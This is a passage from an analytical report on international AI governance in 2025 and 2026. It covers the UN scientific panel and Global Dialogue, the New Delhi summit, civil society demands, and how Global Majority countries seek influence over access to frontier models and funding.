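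**Payment.** Charging users prevents waste and covers the cost of computing, but it directs a scarce tool to those with money. The computing cost may be manageable. A program with ten million lines of code contains roughly 100 million tokens, so reading it once would cost about $800 at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens. A serious search for flaws reads the code many times and also produces output, which usually costs more than input, and Mythos may have a different price. Even if searching a national payment system's code cost 100 times as much, a donor could easily pay the $80,000. The donor would also need to pay people to check the findings and repair the flaws, which could take months after the search ended.

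## 2025 to 2026: the UN panel, the New Delhi summit and the Geneva dialogue

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government decided who could use the strongest American models, and no other country had a vote. The UN General Assembly, in which all member states vote, had meanwhile created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can give orders to a company or a government, but the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, included most of the 118 countries that the UN's advisory body had counted as absent from earlier AI diplomacy.

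### What the General Assembly created

The Assembly set up both bodies through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. Member states had agreed to create them a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. An independent review chose them from more than 2,600 applicants to an open call, according to UN press text carried by IT-Online, a South African news site. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that they come from all five UN regional groups. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a rich country, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a developing one. Regional balance can affect which questions the panel studies, but it doesn't give members' governments a say in the findings.

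The panel's mandate is "strictly scientific, non-political", according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. It can assess whether a safeguard works in Swahili, for example, but it can't tell governments to require that safeguard. It also can't make a developer hand over a model for testing.

The Dialogue has a different limit. The United Nations' *FAQ* explains that the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum and that each session ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. The UN presents this as a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing. This helps a two-person delegation, which would probably do badly in a long negotiation over wording, but it also means that the delegation can't insist on a sentence or block one.

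Travel support for the Dialogue depends on voluntary contributions, which the resolution requires the UN to make public. The ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry paid for participants from developing countries to attend the first session. No AI company was among the donors, which avoids an obvious conflict of interest. But a country's chance to send a specialist may depend on whether a donor is interested that year.

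### What the panel found about access

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue. It warned that "access to AI tools alone does not produce equal benefit", as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*. A country that relies on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards, its safeguards and how well it fits local needs.

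Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* describes the same argument in terms of capacity. The panel's idea of an AI divide includes gaps in the ability to build infrastructure, train people, regulate AI and influence international rules. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Having a strategy is a weak measure of capacity, since a government can publish one without hiring technical staff. But a government without one will find it harder to decide what to ask for in Geneva.

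The panel also reported that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are not active in major AI governance discussions. This is almost certainly the advisory body's 2024 count, which was already out of date as a measure of who attends meetings. Delegations from 163 countries went to Geneva a few days later. If all of them represented UN members, only 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 countries attended.

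The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, had urged the panel to consider AI's impacts, benefit sharing and governance in poorer countries. The panel can supply evidence on all three. A finance minister questioning a supplier's claims can now cite an assessment that no company paid for. But governments still decide who should share what, and the preliminary report, written in a few months, is only a start. The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

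### New Delhi: a wider agenda and a voluntary declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, after earlier summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It was the first of the series in a Global Majority country. The summits' titles changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact" as their agenda changed. Governments mainly discussed the dangers of the most capable models at Bletchley, but in New Delhi they spent much more time on health, farming, public services and access to computing power.

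Attendance also widened, from 28 countries at Bletchley to more than 100 at New Delhi. More than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. That was an improvement on Paris a year earlier, where the United States and Britain both refused to sign.

The declaration is voluntary. It refers to a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which encourages wider access to basic AI resources but doesn't oblige anyone to provide chips, models or money. This probably helps explain why both frontier states could accept it. In June, less than four months later, the US government barred all foreigners from Fable 5, including citizens of India and every other country that had endorsed the declaration. The summit had put access on the agenda, but it hadn't given anyone a right to access that they could invoke against the ban.

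### Who came to Geneva

Attendance figures for the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July differ. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), counts more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives nearly 170 states. The UN's own record gives 163 countries and just over 3,000 people, as does the co-chairs' summary, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The lower figures are more reliable because the organisers published them after the event. The higher ones may include people who registered but didn't attend.

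Even 163 countries is a very high turnout for a first meeting, and the delegations included six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. But two days leaves little speaking time for that many countries. At three minutes per delegation, the speeches alone would take more than eight hours. Two thematic discussions also sometimes ran at the same time, so a country with only one AI specialist had to choose between them.

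Governments' statements in Geneva didn't divide neatly between North and South. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all mentioned human rights. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, didn't, and neither did Japan. The EJIL: Talk! post concludes that access to AI was the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue might produce real commitments.

### What 1,532 submissions can tell us

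Before the Dialogue, the UN received 1,532 written submissions. The press text reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Because of how the UN gathered the answers, this difference doesn't show that governments want AI and everyone else fears it.

The UN used an online form, which the OECD (2026) and many others filled in. It listed the resolution's seven themes and let each respondent choose up to four:

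- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- interoperability, or how well different countries' rules work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Respondents didn't rank their choices, so the theme that came "first" in a group was presumably the one selected by the most respondents. Suppose 80 of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 78 chose safety, while 78 of 100 civil society organizations chose capacity-building and 80 chose safety. The two groups would have different top priorities even though more than three-quarters of each group chose each theme. The press text gives the order but no percentages, so the real gap could be this small or much larger.

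The wording of the question also matters, because the form asked for priorities for urgent action and for active engagement by the respondent's own organisation. A ministry that runs training courses has good reason to tick capacity-building, and a digital rights group that investigates harmful systems to tick safety, even if they agree about what the world needs most.

The respondents were also self-selected. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. That is encouraging, but an individual's submission counts as much as one from a coalition with dozens of members, and organisations with staff who follow UN processes are more likely to hear about the form. It also isn't clear how much of the difference between governments and other groups is a difference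 between countries. The same pattern would appear if most governments that replied were from developing countries, while many companies and universities were from rich ones.

The result is therefore reasonable evidence that governments care a lot about capacity-building, which fits what they said in Geneva, but very weak evidence that they care less about safety than their citizens do.

The UN then grouped the seven themes into four clusters for discussion. One cluster combined capacity-building with access and digital foundations. Open-source software, data and models was the only theme missing from the cluster titles. Participants could still raise it, and some side events covered open models, but a country that had made it a top priority had no obvious session for it.

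### One demand, from submission to summary

Several Global Majority groups asked in writing for money to build AI capacity. In their *CCG GNI submission to UNGD consultation* (2026), CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI) asked the Dialogue to create dedicated funding for governments and civic groups in the Global Majority. The Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD* (2026) proposed building on the planned UN fund for AI, with a way to track the financing and a roadmap for capacity-building.

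| Date in 2026 | What happened to the demand |
|---|---|
| April and May | Civil society groups ask for dedicated money and a way to track it |
| 3 July | Two Global South coalitions ask for investment in publicly owned computing power |
| 6–7 July | Guterres presses for a Global Fund for AI and announces a network for capacity-building |
| 8 September | The co-chairs call "sustained investment" essential, without naming a payer, a sum or a deadline |
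| 23 November | The fund is still a proposal |

The September entry refers to the four points of "emerging convergence" in the co-chairs' summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The first point includes a warning against building "access alone" without capacity, and the second covers gaps in computing power, data and skills. CADE reports that the summary also records calls for more investment in those three areas and in institutions.

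The points of convergence include the need for money but no mechanism for providing or tracking it. The co-chairs would probably have written much the same sentence about that need without any civil society submissions, because Guterres had proposed the fund in 2025, before anyone filled in the form, and governments had put capacity-building first themselves.

The tracking request is a better test because it is more specific. The UN launched a Partnerships Hub that collected more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives, mainly to make them visible and encourage cooperation. A donor can get public credit there for a training programme, but a tracker would also have to check whether the programme took place and whether the money reached its intended recipients.

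A demand for multilingual tests of AI models may do better, since it requires engineers and linguists rather than a billion dollars. The Tech Global Institute, a research and advocacy group that works on technology in the Global Majority, asked for such tests, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed that governments work on multilingual evaluation methods before the 2027 session, along with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. There is no evidence that Costa Rica got the idea from the institute, but a government that adopts a request can raise it again.

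### Civil society's objections and the organisers' replies

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions, made the July request for public computing power. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists their five demands, which include accountability for companies, fairer data rules and public computing power. They also want to end "AI extractivism", by which they mean using the South's labour, minerals, land, energy and water without giving its people a fair share of the benefits or any control.

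Their fifth demand is to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which every country has a duty to act, but those that did more to cause the problem and have more money must do more. The principle is harder to apply to AI, which has no measure comparable to a country's past emissions. Computing power might serve as one, since it can be roughly counted, but the frontier states would have to agree to a rule that makes them pay most of the cost.

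The statement also claims that a handful of American and Chinese companies control more than 90 percent of AI data-centre capacity. This figure fits counts of cloud hubs better than estimates of chip ownership, but the coalitions' main point doesn't depend on which measure is used.

Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, make a more fundamental objection. They think the UN treats more access to AI as good in itself, and so avoids asking who profits from it and whether AI works in development projects at all. They also found that participants discussed harms but said little about which companies and governments caused them. Their objection is a useful warning against buying systems for their own sake, but it doesn't show that access is a distraction. A country can hardly judge whether a model helps its clinics if nobody there can test it, and developing countries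 themselves asked for capacity.

They add that warfare was largely missing from the discussion. That is unsurprising, since the resolution covers only non-military AI, but it doesn't explain why domestic surveillance also got so little attention.

#### How people could take part

The Tech Global Institute also wanted regional units to audit AI systems, and wanted developers to disclose failure rates by language and gender. For the Dialogue, it asked for interpretation, regional consultations and money for grassroots groups. The UN met part of this request by holding regional consultations and paying for some travel.

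After the meeting, five civil society coalitions and networks wrote a joint assessment. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises their requests for help with visas, a share of the speaking slots for developing countries, and at least two weeks' notice for speakers. Two weeks would help a speaker from Dhaka, who needs a visa and a flight, more than a lobbyist based in Geneva, who can accept an invitation the day before.

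They had also hoped the summary would include "red lines", such as bans on social scoring and biometric mass surveillance, but none of the four points of convergence contains a ban.

The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggests another way to follow up on harms. The Human Rights Council and the committees that monitor human rights treaties could examine AI systems after deployment. These bodies already exist and question governments in public, so they could start sooner than a new institution could, but they have much less influence over foreign companies than over governments.

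The organisers' main reply to these criticisms is that the Dialogue is a first step and its value should grow over time. That is fair after one session, but it will be less convincing if the summary of the third session repeats that of the first.

#### The AI for Good commission

The sharpest dispute was about the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched just after the Dialogue, at the AI for Good summit in the same building. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Rwandan president Paul Kagame and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff unveiled it with the ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. The commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. It is supposed to widen access and build trust, but it can't make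 rules.

The commission has no members from civil society or universities. An open letter to Bogdan-Martin objected that states and companies should not be the only ones shaping AI governance. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed it, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear when a system fails those people.

The objection is strong because the commission's members include companies that sell the chips and cloud services it may recommend. A few independent members could make that conflict visible, though they wouldn't remove it. But executives can commit their companies' money, which most academics can't. The commission is modeled on the Broadband Commission of 2010, and a quarter of the world's people are still offline. Many more would be offline if nothing had changed since 2010, so this doesn't prove that the Broadband Commission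 failed, but it is hard to tell how much of the growth in internet access a voluntary commission caused.

At the same summit, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power instead of "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach for now. Both were being realistic, but neither explained in these remarks how a small country could get more power.

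### The American position

The United States did not break consensus on the resolution in August 2025. By September it was openly opposed, and it spoke out in the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the appointment of the 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

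Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as outside or on the margins of the Geneva meeting. Neither its government nor China's is on the AI for Good commission. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the objection to anything resembling global governance.

The 2026 Dialogue can't negotiate a text, so it can't govern anyone, and the American worry about it is exaggerated. The argument is stronger when applied to what may follow, because non-binding UN language can become the starting point for binding rules elsewhere. A government that expects to dislike those rules may prefer not to help write them.

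American absence is a serious loss for the other participants, who can't question the government that controls most chip exports. Aneja and Gupta add that smaller countries often follow Washington's lead. The absence also leaves more room for China, which speaks with the Group of 77 and co-leads a UN group of friends on AI capacity-building with Zambia. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The countries with the most to lose from a dangerous incident abroad were not part of the deal.

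### Ways to gain weight

A seat alone gives a country little influence, so governments have tried several ways to gain more. These approaches have a short record in AI, and some of the best evidence on them comes from other fields.

**Regional positions.** The African Union gained a permanent seat in the G20 in 2023, where South Africa had been the only African member. Others can also cite the African Union's common AI strategy. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input*, for example, bases its case on Africa's existing policy debates. But agreement on a goal doesn't guarantee funding, as the wait for the Kigali summit's AI fund shows.

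ASEAN is a cautionary example for countries that hope to bargain as a bloc. When the American chip rules of November 2026 named four of its members, Indonesia and Malaysia announced separate responses. Members the rules did not name, such as the Philippines, may gain if data-centre investors move there, so they have little reason to bargain for their neighbours.

Latin American and Caribbean countries have done well at getting important roles. El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue with Estonia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the second. They have been less successful at following through. Five Latin American countries helped draft the Council of Europe's convention, but only Uruguay has signed it. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* describes workshops where experts from the region looked for common ground with Europeans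 and Canadians before the Dialogue, including on standards and data governance.

Uruguay's case also shows the drawback of a common position. Uruguay is a member of the Group of 77, yet the group's statement left out the human rights language that Uruguay used in its own. A joint statement by more than 130 states carries weight, but it can include only what all of them accept.

**Coalitions of middle powers** can agree faster because they are smaller and choose their members. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the G7 discussions of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. This let them give their views on supply chains and incident sharing, but gave them no right to use the American models under discussion. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that Britain could bring middle powers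 together to make their national rules compatible, because it talks to both the US and China and has links to poorer countries through the Commonwealth. The idea is sensible, but a British-led coalition would have to show that countries such as Kenya were helping to choose its aims.

The best precedent for sharing technical staff comes from climate talks. Small island states pooled their negotiators in a single alliance, used outside scientists, and got the aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement of 2015. Few could have argued the science alone. But the agreement hasn't made large emitters cut emissions fast enough to meet that aim.

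China has shown what a prepared technical team can do in AI standards. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's new effort on testing AI models, which builds on a 2025 standard for comparing them. Stokel-Walker quotes the chair of an ITU study group, who praised China for planning and organising while Western executives had forgotten what the ITU was. If a testing standard covers only a few languages, a model can pass it and still be unsafe in another, such as Hausa. Global Majority countries could send a few shared specialists to standards groups for far less than the cost of a data centre. The specialists would need to stay for years, because standards take a long time to write.

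**Bargaining with markets, minerals or energy.** Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 to make companies process it in the country. Investment in smelters followed, and the value of its nickel exports rose several-fold. But Chinese companies own much of the industry, and in 2022 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the ban. The policy's success depended on Indonesia having the world's largest nickel reserves, and few countries hold a similar position in any mineral that AI needs.

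A large market has been less useful so far. Brazil and Indonesia have some of the largest user bases for AI, but both ended up on the American list of countries that need chip licences. Buyers in India don't need these licences, but neither do buyers in Kenya or Nigeria, so this isn't evidence that India benefited from joining Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI. Cheap power has helped the Gulf states, which can combine it with enormous amounts of capital, but a country with cheap power and expensive credit has much less to offer.

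These methods work best together. Without specialists, a bloc tends to ask for things in general terms, and specialists can be right and still be ignored if no bloc backs them. Countries can use their minerals and markets to get a supplier to listen, but a government will get a useful contract only if it knows exactly what it wants.

### What is set for 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea will co-chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Many participants will need American visas, so who attends could depend on the visa help that civil society groups requested for this session.

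The new co-chairs have a harder task than the first pair. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Dialogue still won't negotiate, but agreeing on common understandings is much closer to negotiation than summarizing what people said. Small states therefore have more reason to prepare precise texts, and the United States has more reason to object.

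According to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), the Dialogue is legitimate because every country can take part, but this also makes it likely to settle on the little that everyone accepts. Agreement will be easiest on protecting children from AI, which was prominent in the first summary and which few governments will oppose. Agreement on computing power and funding will be harder because it would imply that somebody has to pay.

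A new Secretary-General will replace Guterres in January 2027. Chatham House points out that the General Assembly created the Dialogue, so the new leader can't abolish it alone but could give it less attention. The change of leader could matter a good deal to the proposed fund, which has depended heavily on Guterres's support and still has no General Assembly resolution behind it.
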